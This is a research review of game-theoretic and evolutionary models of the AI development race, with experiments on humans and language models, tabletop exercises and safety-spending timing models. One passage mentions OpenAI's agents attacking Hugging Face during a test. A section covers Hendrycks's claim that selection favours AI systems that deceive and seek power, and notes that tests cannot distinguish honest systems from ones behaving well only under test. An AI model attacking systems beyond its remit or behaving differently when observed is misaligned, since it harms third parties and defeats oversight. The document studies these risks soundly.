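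More rivals usually mean a faster race in Gan's model. When there are two developers, they spend 11% of their computing power on research, and the risk is 53%. Three developers spend 50%, which raises the risk to 75%, and four or five spend the maximum, which raises it to 81%. These figures rest on the assumption that a larger industry is no more dangerous than a smaller one at the same research share, so the increase comes entirely from incentives.

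In this model, publishing all capability findings immediately would slow developers to the pace of the common rule, as noted in the discussion of one-shot races. If only the prize for speed were removed, they would still spend more than five times as much on research as under that rule, because each would continue to ignore most of the shared danger.

If only one of the three developers adopts the common rule, the risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as if all three followed it. The other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. A smaller cut by one developer could even make its rivals speed up. With three developers, that happens if the prize is less than three times what each developer would be worth without it. Gan's calibration lies exactly on this boundary, so it cannot show which way rivals would react to a small cut.

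Developers in Gan's model also have to stick to one research share, so none can slow down on condition that the others follow. Such conditional slowing makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. Gan's result is a good reason to doubt pledges that a company makes alone, but it has little bearing on agreements in which each developer can resume racing if another breaks its promise.

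On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

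Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from going faster. It could lower the risk by making developers take more care. If all three used 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. They would also raise their research share to 75%, all that remained, which would offset some of the benefit. With the same share for safety, a research rule that applied to all three would reduce the risk to 4%.

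In Gan's model, developers cannot discover what their rivals are doing and react, so the model could leave out a benefit of audits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an auditor who promptly told rivals about a company's internal progress could make pacing possible without any limit on speed. The accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so it probably forgoes most of this benefit.

### Deploying at a loss

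Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about what danger can do. Two players are close to having artificial general intelligence, and the first to deploy it takes the whole prize, *V*. Deployment costs *I*. The AI is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both players lose *D*, whichever of them deployed it. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{leader: } \pi V-(1-\pi)D-I, \qquad \text{follower: } -(1-\pi)D$$

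The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it does not affect the choice between them. A player prefers to lead whenever *V* is above *I*/π, however large the loss *D* is. Deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

In an invented case with *I* = 10, π = 0.8, *D* = 200 and a prize of 50, deploying is worth 40 − 40 − 10 = −10, and letting the rival deploy is worth −40. Both players therefore rush to deploy, even though each expects to lose by it. This happens for any prize between 12.5 and 62.5. If a catastrophe would be twice as bad, the range widens to between 12.5 and 112.5, so the added danger makes more deployments an expected loss but does not prevent any of them.

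Tan infers that a warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not deter anyone just by showing how bad a catastrophe could be. It could speed up the race if a player believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. In Tan's example, a player that gives its own AI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's a 75% chance would deploy for any positive prize, because deploying first seems to protect everyone.

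A real accident would probably also make players less confident in their own systems. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4 for both players, the prize needed to trigger deployment would double from 12.5 to 25. But deployment would now be worthwhile only with a prize of at least 325, so the change in behaviour would be much too small.

The nearest thing to a warning shot so far is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Amodei cites this incident and the recent acceleration of AI research as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The incident evidently changed minds, but he responded by asking for coordination and government help, and Anthropic did not commit to slowing down alone. This fits Tan's exception that a warning shot can work if it leads to new rules that change what players gain or lose.

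### Making the leader pay

One such rule is a liability that falls only on the player that deploys. Because the penalty no longer appears in both payoffs, it does not cancel. In the example, a penalty of 200, equal to *D*, raises the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. This prevents every deployment whose expected value to the leader, before the penalty, is negative. Tan recommends a penalty of 2*D*, because each player loses *D* in a catastrophe. This raises the threshold to 112.5, the point at which deployment starts to benefit the two players combined.

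Tan acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe as security. The rule is more realistic for disasters that companies and courts would survive, and even a partial penalty raises the deployment threshold somewhat. Because no court could collect after an extinction, Tan wants developers to deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. In Tan's formula, however, the leader pays when its AI turns out to be unsafe. The two versions give the same incentives only if certificates reliably distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, and nobody can yet do that for the most dangerous systems.

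Sharing the prize also raises the threshold, again to 112.5 if the follower receives 44% of *V* in the example. At 50%, neither player ever gains from deploying first. Rivals could share the prize through a windfall clause of the kind Bova and colleagues studied, if the promise were credible.

Tan is less confident about verification alone. Verification slows the race while a rival is far from finishing, because a player then has time to wait. Near the end, it could speed the race up, because a player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

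### How much danger a developer removes by holding back

More danger can end a race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, slows the race in Gan's and has no effect in Tan's. The models differ mainly in how much danger a developer can remove by holding back. In Tan's model, holding back removes no danger because the rival deploys an equally risky system instead. In Gan's, each of three developers controls a third of the danger when all use the same research share. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a developer that is ahead can remove all the danger by staying on the safety line, but only until its rival catches up. If the two are level and the rival keeps racing, slowing down removes no danger.

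Tan's cancellation therefore depends on assuming that somebody will deploy. In the invented case, both players would get zero if neither deployed, which is better than the −10 from leading. Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players can still agree to hold back and a large enough danger makes restraint stable. Tan replies that the race is already under way. But it can still slow down if developers can see each other and respond, so the disagreement is about how real rivals would behave.

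Leads among AI developers were two months or less in late 2025, so a competitor that kept racing would soon have caught up with a leader that slowed down alone. Danger alone therefore gives developers only a weak reason to slow down first, but it can give them a strong reason to keep a joint slowdown going.

A mutual slowdown would be hardest to sustain near the end of takeoff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race never ends, so the threat to resume racing can always deter rivals from breaking the slowdown. In Tan's model, the race ends with one deployment, after which a rival cannot retaliate. If the first superintelligence would permanently decide the race, the threat would weaken as its arrival approached, which is also when most of the danger falls in Gan's scenario.

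## Evolutionary models of the race and experiments that test them

The race models in the last two sections assume that developers work out how their rivals will respond. In evolutionary models, developers instead copy whoever is doing well. Researchers have recently tested how people and language models behave in one of these races.

### How copying spreads a strategy

The modeller starts with a population of developers, usually 100, who race against each other in pairs or small groups. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with that of another developer chosen at random. It adopts the other's strategy with probability

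$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(f_{\text{other}}-f_{\text{own}})}}$$

Here *f* is the payoff and β is the strength of selection, which measures how strongly differences in payoff affect whom developers copy. If the other developer earns 10 units more, the probability of copying it is 52% when β is 0.01, 73% when β is 0.1 and almost 100% when β is 1. With weak selection, developers often copy one with a lower payoff than their own, perhaps because they misread the market.

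Occasionally a developer tries a strategy that nobody else is using. If this is rare, the new strategy either takes over the whole population or dies out before another appears. The population therefore nearly always uses a single strategy, and the model's output is the share of time the population spends with each one. When two strategies compete in a large population, the one that earns more against an even mix of both is more likely to take over.

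### A race to a nearby prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard model. Two developers race towards a prize *B* that is *W* steps away. A safe developer advances one step per round and pays a cost *c* for its precautions. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances *s* > 1 steps. In each round the two also divide revenue of *b* in proportion to their speeds. A developer loses everything with probability *p* if it is always unsafe, and *p*/2 if it is unsafe half of the time.

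Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer plays tit-for-tat, starting safe and then copying its opponent's last move.

Suppose first that the prize is so close and so large that the revenue along the way hardly matters. The table shows the average payoff per round to the developer on the left, in units of *B*/2*W*:

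| | Against always safe | Against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | 2*s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*) |

Two safe developers reach the prize at the same time and split it. An unsafe developer beats a safe one and keeps the whole prize, unless a disaster occurs. Two unsafe developers also split the prize but reach it in fewer rounds than two safe ones, so each earns more per round.

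A population of safe developers earns more than a population of unsafe ones if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), which gives

$$p > 1-\frac{1}{s}$$

To find out which strategy spreads, add up each row. Safety is more likely to take over if 1 + 0 > 2*s*(1 − *p*) + *s*(1 − *p*), which gives

$$p > 1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, the two boundaries are a 33% and a 78% chance of disaster. Above 78%, the risk is high enough that safe development spreads without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would earn more if all developed safely, so regulation is useful. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and also gives the higher average payoff.

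The change at the upper boundary can be sudden. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which presents an early draft of the model, calculates that the population is unsafe 81% of the time when the disaster probability is 75%, but almost never when it is 90%.

Conditional safety does not help when the prize is near. A developer that is safe in the first round falls permanently behind an unsafe rival, as in Han's earlier two-team races, so the boundary stays at 78%.

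More competitors make things worse. With *N* developers in each race, the upper boundary becomes

$$p > 1-\frac{1}{N H_N\,s}, \qquad H_N = 1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$$

With five developers, the upper boundary is 94%. One unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. The lower boundary does not change, so regulation would help over a wider range of risks.

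For short races, Han and colleagues again want policy to target development speed, but their formulas suggest that a partial slowdown would achieve little. Cutting the speed advantage from 50% to 10% lowers the upper boundary only from 78% to 70%, because the unsafe developer still finishes first and takes the whole prize. If the advantage disappeared, the two would finish together and share the prize, and safety would spread at any disaster probability above zero.

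### A race to a distant prize

When the prize is very far away, developers' payoffs come mainly from the revenue they earn each round. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each, before accounting for disaster. If one is safe and the other unsafe, the safe one earns 0.6 and the unsafe one 2.4.

In a long race, a conditionally safe developer loses very little to an unsafe rival, since it is at a disadvantage in only one round out of perhaps a million. When two such developers meet, both stay safe and avoid the risk of disaster. Reciprocity can therefore keep a long race safe at disaster probabilities that would make a short one unsafe.

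The boundaries also depend on monitoring. In the model, an inspector catches unsafe developers with some probability in each round, and a developer that is caught earns nothing from its product in that round. The formulas in Han and colleagues give these boundaries:

| Disaster probability above which ... | Near prize | Distant prize, no monitoring | Distant prize, 50% chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
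| everyone earns more if all are safe | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| conditional safety beats always unsafe | 78% | 25% | 17% |
| always safe beats always unsafe | 78% | 64% | 0% |

In the long race without monitoring, when the probability of disaster is between 25% and 50%, developers are conditionally safe but would earn more on average if they were all unsafe. At 30%, for example, each would earn 1.4 per round instead of 1. Han and colleagues infer that policy should encourage risk-taking in this range, and that stricter monitoring would make the outcome worse.

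Much of this result comes from one line of the payoff formula, which reduces the always unsafe developer's payoff for the risk of disaster but not that of its conditionally safe opponent, although that opponent is also unsafe from the second round on. This makes sense if only the winner of a race can suffer a disaster. If both developers carried the risk, the 25% boundary would rise to 50%, exactly the point where universal safety starts to give a higher payoff. Without monitoring, reciprocity would then produce the better outcome by itself, and there would be no reason to encourage risk.

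### When regulation does harm

In the model, safety rules can also do harm in the short race. If the probability of disaster is 10% and cutting corners makes developers 50% faster, a population of unsafe developers earns 1.35 units per round. Forcing them all to be safe lowers this to 1, a loss of about a quarter.

This calculation puts a very high value on speed. Because the model averages payoffs per round, reaching the prize in two-thirds of the time is worth 50% more, as if the developers could immediately start another race for an equally large prize. That may be reasonable for a series of ordinary products. But if the prize can be won only once, two unsafe developers share the same amount as two safe ones and just get it sooner. If we count the total prize instead of the average per round, universal safety is better at any disaster probability above zero, and the range in which regulation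 does harm disappears. Unsafe development would still spread at disaster probabilities up to 67%. Giving earlier arrival some value would bring back a range in which regulation does harm, but probably a much smaller one.

The average payoff also covers only the developers, not the users and bystanders, who might suffer most from a disaster. The model therefore gives little support for tolerating unsafe development of a technology that could kill people outside the industry.

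In the model, a race is short when the prize divided by the number of remaining steps is much larger than the revenue from each step. Developers who believe that the first superintelligence would bring them enormous wealth or power may therefore behave as if the race were short, even with many steps to go. According to the early draft, announcing that artificial general intelligence is imminent could speed up the race and reduce precautions.

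Writing for a general audience, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) argued against applying one rule to all AI races. Their simulations suggested that the races due to end soonest would be the most important to regulate. A regulator would have difficulty choosing the right rule because it depends on *p* and *s*, which nobody has measured for frontier AI.

### Penalties, rewards, networks and pledges

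Later versions of the model add tools that a regulator or an industry could use, such as the rewards and punishments in a 2021 extension. Punishment slows down unsafe developers, which can make a race safer when the risk is moderate but holds back useful innovation when the risk is low. Rewards that speed up safe developers avoid this problem in several of the cases studied. Cost aside, that makes them the better choice for a regulator who doesn't know how large the risk is.

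In another extension, published in 2022, developers can sign binding pledges to act safely, and sanctions fall only on those who break them. A developer in a low-risk race can decline to sign and continue at full speed. In short races, this arrangement produced good outcomes at every level of risk examined, whereas sanctions on all risk-taking sometimes did harm. The pledges work in the model only if they are enforceable, and the White House Accord has no penalties.

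The basic model also assumes that any developer can meet and copy any other. In 2022, Theodor Cimpeanu and others instead used networks in which a few developers have many connections and most have few. On these networks, the behavior that spreads conflicted much less with the behavior that benefits everyone, and influencing a few well-connected developers could shift the whole population. This is encouraging for an industry with a handful of leaders whose methods everyone studies, but if a leader were known for cutting corners, others could copy that too.

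### A disaster that leaves nobody to copy

In evolutionary models, imitation makes developers safer because reckless ones lose money and others stop copying them. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper on technology races between states, Stafford and Trager (2022) object that this approach assumes selection can weed out unsafe developers. In their own model, players look ahead and one player's failure can hurt the others.

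Han and colleagues tested a version of the model in which a disaster also destroys some or all of the safe opponent's payoff. In the short race, the boundaries stay the same because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost no payoff left to destroy. In the long race, sharing the damage makes unsafe development more common. Without monitoring, complete sharing raises the boundary for always being safe from 64% to 74%.

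This only partly answers the objection, because the damage is limited to developers in the same race. The rest of the population keeps its payoffs and can still serve as an example, whereas a global catastrophe would leave no such survivors.

Suppose instead that a disaster in the short-race calculation wipes out every developer's payoff, safe or unsafe, with the same probability. The factor 1 − *p* then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Safety spreads only if 1 > 3*s*, which is impossible because *s* is above 1. Unsafe development would win however likely the disaster, for the same reason that danger has no deterrent effect in Tan's model.

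Evolutionary race models are most useful for failures that companies survive and learn from, such as a lawsuit or a product withdrawn from sale. They could also describe how safety practices spread before the most dangerous systems exist. They give no reason to expect that competition would remove a developer whose first serious mistake killed everyone.

### Selection among AI systems

Evolution could also act on the AI systems themselves. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble those they came from, and some variants must leave more successors than others.

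AI systems plausibly meet all three conditions for natural selection. Developers train many different systems, build new ones with the data and methods of their predecessors, and make more copies of those that sell. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that take over human work, deceive people and gain power. This could happen even if nobody wanted it. If companies that keep a person in charge of every decision lose business to those that don't, systems that need less supervision will spread.

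Small advantages add up quickly when generations are short. Suppose 1% of AI systems have some trait, and these systems leave 5% more copies per generation than the rest. Systems with the trait would make up half of the total after about 94 generations. This would take more than 2,000 years in a population that reproduced as slowly as people do, but less than eight years if a new generation appeared every month.

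The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that meeting the three conditions does not make selfishness likely. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made dogs friendlier and more obedient than wolves. AI development resembles breeding more than evolution in the wild, because people with foresight choose which systems to copy and can select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich did agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision, natural selection could make them very dangerous.

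This seems the stronger position, though breeders can select only for what they can observe. A developer who relies on tests can't distinguish an honest system from one that merely behaves well during them. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) suggest studying training on human ratings as a form of cultural selection. Their research agenda includes the question of when persuasive but ungrounded output would come to dominate a mixed society of people and AI.

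Competition affects how carefully developers select which models to keep and build on. A developer might withdraw a profitable model because of a worrying test result, but this is costly if competitors keep selling models with the same fault. The argument would be easier to judge with figures on how often developers reject a capable system for safety reasons and how much business they lose when they do.

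### People in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested Han's model with human players. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company. In each round, both chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The payoffs per round were those of the long race above: 1 each if both were safe, 2 each if both were unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one.

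The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Winners and tied players, but not losers, then risked losing all their earnings from the race. Their risk was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of their moves that had been unsafe.

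Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected participants to choose the unsafe move less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their moves. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round onwards, participants in both groups chose the unsafe move 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble made no detectable difference.

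The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum risk after seeing that people weren't behaving as the original model predicted. Participants in this group acted unsafely 64% of the time, significantly more than the others in a simple comparison. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum and 43% of the group with a 90% maximum. In regressions that control for nationality and other differences, the effect of the maximum risk is no longer statistically significant.

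The payoffs may explain why the difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90% mattered so little. In a nine-round race against an opponent who is always safe, a player who is also always safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who makes a single unsafe move wins by half a step and expects far more in either group, about 103 units at a maximum risk of 60% or 99 at 90%. Han's three strategies do not include such a player, who is neither always unsafe nor reacting to the opponent.

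### What seemed to drive unsafe moves

After the registered tests failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people answered unsafe moves with unsafe moves. In one of the simpler regressions, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%.

That estimate depends on the statistical method. Some pairs may contain two reckless people, who would appear to be copying each other. The registered method accounts for this by allowing each pair its own general level of unsafe play. Under that method, the estimated effect of the opponent's last move was less than half as large as in a comparable regression without this allowance, and it was no longer clearly different from zero (p = 0.057). The registered method has its own problems in short games, because a player's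 earlier moves help determine the pair's average. Some reciprocity is likely, but its strength is uncertain.

The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind drives unsafe play, is weaker still. In the full regression, being further ahead reduced unsafe play after a round in which both players had been safe. This result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the researchers leave the player's first move out of the regression (p = 0.11). For players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. The claim is plausible, since earlier experiments with contests also found that people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win, but this experiment adds only modest support for it.

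Fernández Domingos and Han then added a fourth strategy to the evolutionary model to suit the data. This strategy opens with an unsafe move and then copies the opponent. With strong selection, the new model predicts that nearly everyone is unsafe at a maximum risk of 10% or 60% and that nearly everyone is safe at 90%, but participants showed no such drop in unsafe play.

The model fitted much better with very weak selection (β = 0.01) and a 5% chance of switching strategy at random. At that selection strength, a developer that sees a rival earning 50 units more copies it only 62% of the time. With these four strategies, pure chance would produce unsafe moves about half of the time, close to the 58% that participants chose overall, so the good fit is weak evidence that people were imitating success. Participants also could not see how other pairs were doing, so the experiment tested how people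 respond to a rival, not the model's copying process.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the same race with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). The table compares how often different players chose the unsafe move at each level of maximum risk. Each figure for a language model comes from ten races in which the model played against a copy of itself.

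| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model with strong selection | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People (from the second round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Two Claude models were more cautious than people on average, but less cautious than GPT-5-nano. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the unsafe move 22% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and GPT-5-nano 17%. Opus 5 chose it almost every time when the risk was 10% and almost never when the risk was 90%.

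Players with similar averages can behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano's 54% over the first five rounds is close to the human 56%, but people responded mainly to their opponent's last move, while no single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only language model that, like people, reacted mostly to its opponent.

Pham and colleagues also grouped players by their moves in the first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's move sequences fell into three. This contrast is less surprising than the paper's title suggests, because the human data come from 340 different people, whereas GPT-5-nano's sixty sequences come from thirty races against itself, which is more like one person playing repeatedly.

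The wording of the prompt mattered far more than people's own attitudes to risk. Telling models that the company's executive liked taking risks, rather than avoiding them, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Researchers who simulate AI companies with language models could therefore get almost any level of unsafe play by changing a sentence in the prompt.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked comprehension in detail for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller and older model that is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models would probably do better, but their unsafe moves are hard to interpret as strategy without a similar check.

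Han's model predicts that more competitors lead to more unsafe play. In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither model showed a steady rise. But these results are a poor test of the prediction because the payoffs change with the number of players. If every company is safe, each gains 1 unit per round in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five.

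### Tabletop exercises

People in the online experiment could only choose between two moves, whereas players in a tabletop exercise can try almost anything. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies over several simulated years. The teams decide what to research, negotiate with each other and take secret actions, and facilitators decide the outcomes.

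Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two other researchers drew lessons from 43 of these games in a 2025 paper. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Teams often reached international agreements but found them harder to keep. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These lessons help identify what the formal models leave out. For example, none of Han's strategies includes stealing a rival's AI model, and a developer that expects theft may have less reason to pay for a lead. Exercises also let officials practise decisions they might have to make within days.

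These games are much less useful for estimating how often something would happen. The facilitators decide whether a risky project ends in disaster, so the results partly reflect their existing beliefs. There is no comparison group, and people who attend a workshop on AI risk may be unusually willing to cooperate. If agreements collapsed in half of the games, a funder could not conclude that a real treaty had a 50% chance of failing. A more informative design would run the same scenario many times and randomly vary one rule between runs, such as whether teams could inspect each other.

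### From a £2 prize to a frontier developer

Participants in the online race could win a few pounds. Their average age was 28, they could not talk to their opponent, and the session took about 20 minutes. Frontier developers have boards, lawyers and reputations, they can negotiate, and they deal with the same rivals for years. Some of these differences would probably make developers more careful than the participants, while a prize worth billions could make them less careful.

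The small stakes weaken some conclusions more than others. If people match a rival's unsafe moves for £2, the impulse to do so does not require a huge prize, so it is reasonable to look for it in companies. But the 56% rate of unsafe moves is almost no guide to how often a company would skip a safety test, because it depends on the payoffs that the researchers chose.

The largest gap between the experiment and the race that worries funders is in who bears the risk. An unsafe player in the experiment risked only their own earnings, and losing players risked nothing, whereas one developer's mistake in the real race could harm everybody. Neither the human nor the language-model study tested whether players hold back when their recklessness endangers others, although disagreements between the theoretical models often depend on this kind of shared danger.

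An experiment with shared losses would be cheap to run. Researchers could also let participants talk, make binding pledges or inspect each other's moves, and could recruit people who work at AI companies. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves suggest several of these changes, including tests of monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns. Such experiments could show which rules stop people from answering unsafe moves with more unsafe moves, and so which rules are worth trying in more realistic settings.

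Estimating the size of any effect would require evidence from companies. Han, Leibo and colleagues propose combining game-theoretic models of developers, regulators and users with experiments and simulations. A useful first step in studying the race itself would be to record how long each developer tests a new model before release, and whether that time shrinks after a rival launches a better one. Developers already have the relevant dates, and an auditor could collect them without seeing technical secrets.

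## How much to spend on safety research, and when

Most safety research costs far more than an experiment with small prizes, and money spent on it this year can't be spent next year. Money that a funder holds back will be useless if AI arrives soon, but if AI arrives late, that money could have grown and could pay for better-informed work.

### Early work and late work

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, compared an hour of work done early with an hour done late. The main reason to wait is what he called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the less anyone knows about its form, so early research may tackle the wrong problem, or one that mainstream researchers would have solved anyway. Correcting a field's direction, training people and persuading others to join are better done early, because their benefits accumulate. Research that has to go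 through many stages in order is also better started early.

Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later, and that work on growing the field was ten times as valuable. He put most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away. If AI could automate research within a few years, the same reasoning now favours direct research over slow investments such as training researchers.

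Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do direct research early even if AI will probably come late. Let *S* stand for the case in which AI arrives within 20 years and *L* for the case in which it arrives in the 50 years after that. The value of a little extra work on the early case, relative to the late one, is

$$\frac{v_S}{v_L} = \frac{p_S}{p_L}\times\frac{n_S}{n_L}\times\frac{r_L}{r_S}$$

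Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how well today's work fits the problem, and *r* is the total work everyone will do before AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of total work adds the same amount to the chance of success, so an extra hour is worth half as much if the total is twice as large.

The median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so extra work on the less likely early case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late case. In a second version, work done today attracts more work later. This favours the late case and lowers the ratio to 0.66. The guesses varied so much that the first version gives a ratio of 0.12 with the lowest guesses and 153 with the highest.

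The second version favours early work once *p*ₛ is more than a third of *p*ₗ, if the other guesses still hold. By October 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030 and 50% by 2040. That put the chance of arrival by 2035, Cotton-Barratt's cutoff, above a quarter, so both versions already favoured early work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* used similar reasoning. Because powerful AI might arrive before 2030, the paper concentrated on methods that developers could quickly add to current systems, and left out more basic research.

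### A two-period example

An invented example shows how the best timing depends on the arrival date. A funder has $100 million to spend now or in five years, and money kept for five years doubles. Spending *x* million in either period produces √*x* units of knowledge, and each unit adds the same amount to the chance that AI goes well. With probability *p*, AI arrives before the second period and the money kept back is useless. The funder therefore maximises

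$$\sqrt{x} + (1-p)\sqrt{2(100-x)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{100}{1+2(1-p)^2}$$

The last column of the table changes one assumption, so that early research counts for only half as much if AI arrives late.

| Chance that AI arrives early | Spend now if research keeps its value | Spend now if half of it becomes obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $33 million | $11 million |
| 10% | $38 million | $16 million |
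| 50% | $67 million | $53 million |
| 90% | $98 million | $98 million |

Obsolescence, one form of Ord's nearsightedness, is a strong reason to wait only if an early arrival is unlikely. A funder who is unsure of *p* also loses little by compromising. If research keeps its value, spending $67 million now achieves at least 89% of the best possible result in every row. Spending $33 million now achieves only 69% when an early arrival is 90% likely.

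The answer changes if research helps only in large amounts. Suppose AI goes well only if research has produced at least 17 units of knowledge. Spending all $100 million now produces only 10, so no plan can protect against an early arrival. Spending a third now and the rest later produces 17.3, which is enough if AI arrives late. The funder should therefore follow that plan even if AI will probably arrive early.

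### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much fuller model. One funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence, meaning a say in what developers do. With their central numbers, money *M*, research *R* and influence *I* change as follows:

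$$\frac{dM}{dt} = rM - x_R - x_I$$

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = x_R^{0.3} - 0.03R, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = c(t)\,x_I^{0.2}I^{0.3} - 0.25I$$

Money grows at the rate *r* and shrinks with spending on research (*x*ᵣ) and influence (*x*ᵢ). Doubling yearly research spending produces only 23% more new research. Old research loses 3% of its value a year, so half is gone after 23 years, while influence halves in less than three years. The factor *c*(*t*) falls as more groups compete for developers' attention. By 2022 a given sum bought 40% less influence than in 2015, and Cook and Corlouer expected the loss to eventually reach 98%.

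Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, *S*. If AGI arrives at time *t*, the chance of success *Q* follows an S-shaped curve. Extra preparedness helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. The funder maximises

$$U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-0.02t}\,dt, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}}$$

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, *l* is the steepness of the curve and *S*₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success. The 2% discount rate mainly allows for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

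The table gives the best average spending for 2022–2030, as a yearly share of the funder's capital. The bottom row has ranges because the paper gives slightly different figures in different places.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

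Cook and Corlouer estimate that funders were spending at most 3% a year. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the best schedule raises the chance of success by 39% in relative terms in the middle row with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the bottom row with a 2050 median, so the timing of spending hardly matters there.

Cook later varied nearly all the inputs at random and found that the best fixed rate was only 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. That exercise used few samples, but it suggests that 35% suits a funder who is fairly confident that AGI is close. The model's roughly 40 inputs are also guesses. Cook wrote that he had "spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more".

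Cook and Corlouer also tried a version in which the funder turns people, skills and trust into direct work that soon loses its value. Spending then peaks after the most likely arrival date, because the funder's resources are still growing quickly. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* asked whether this counterintuitive result was a reason to reject the model.

### The same model with 2026 inputs

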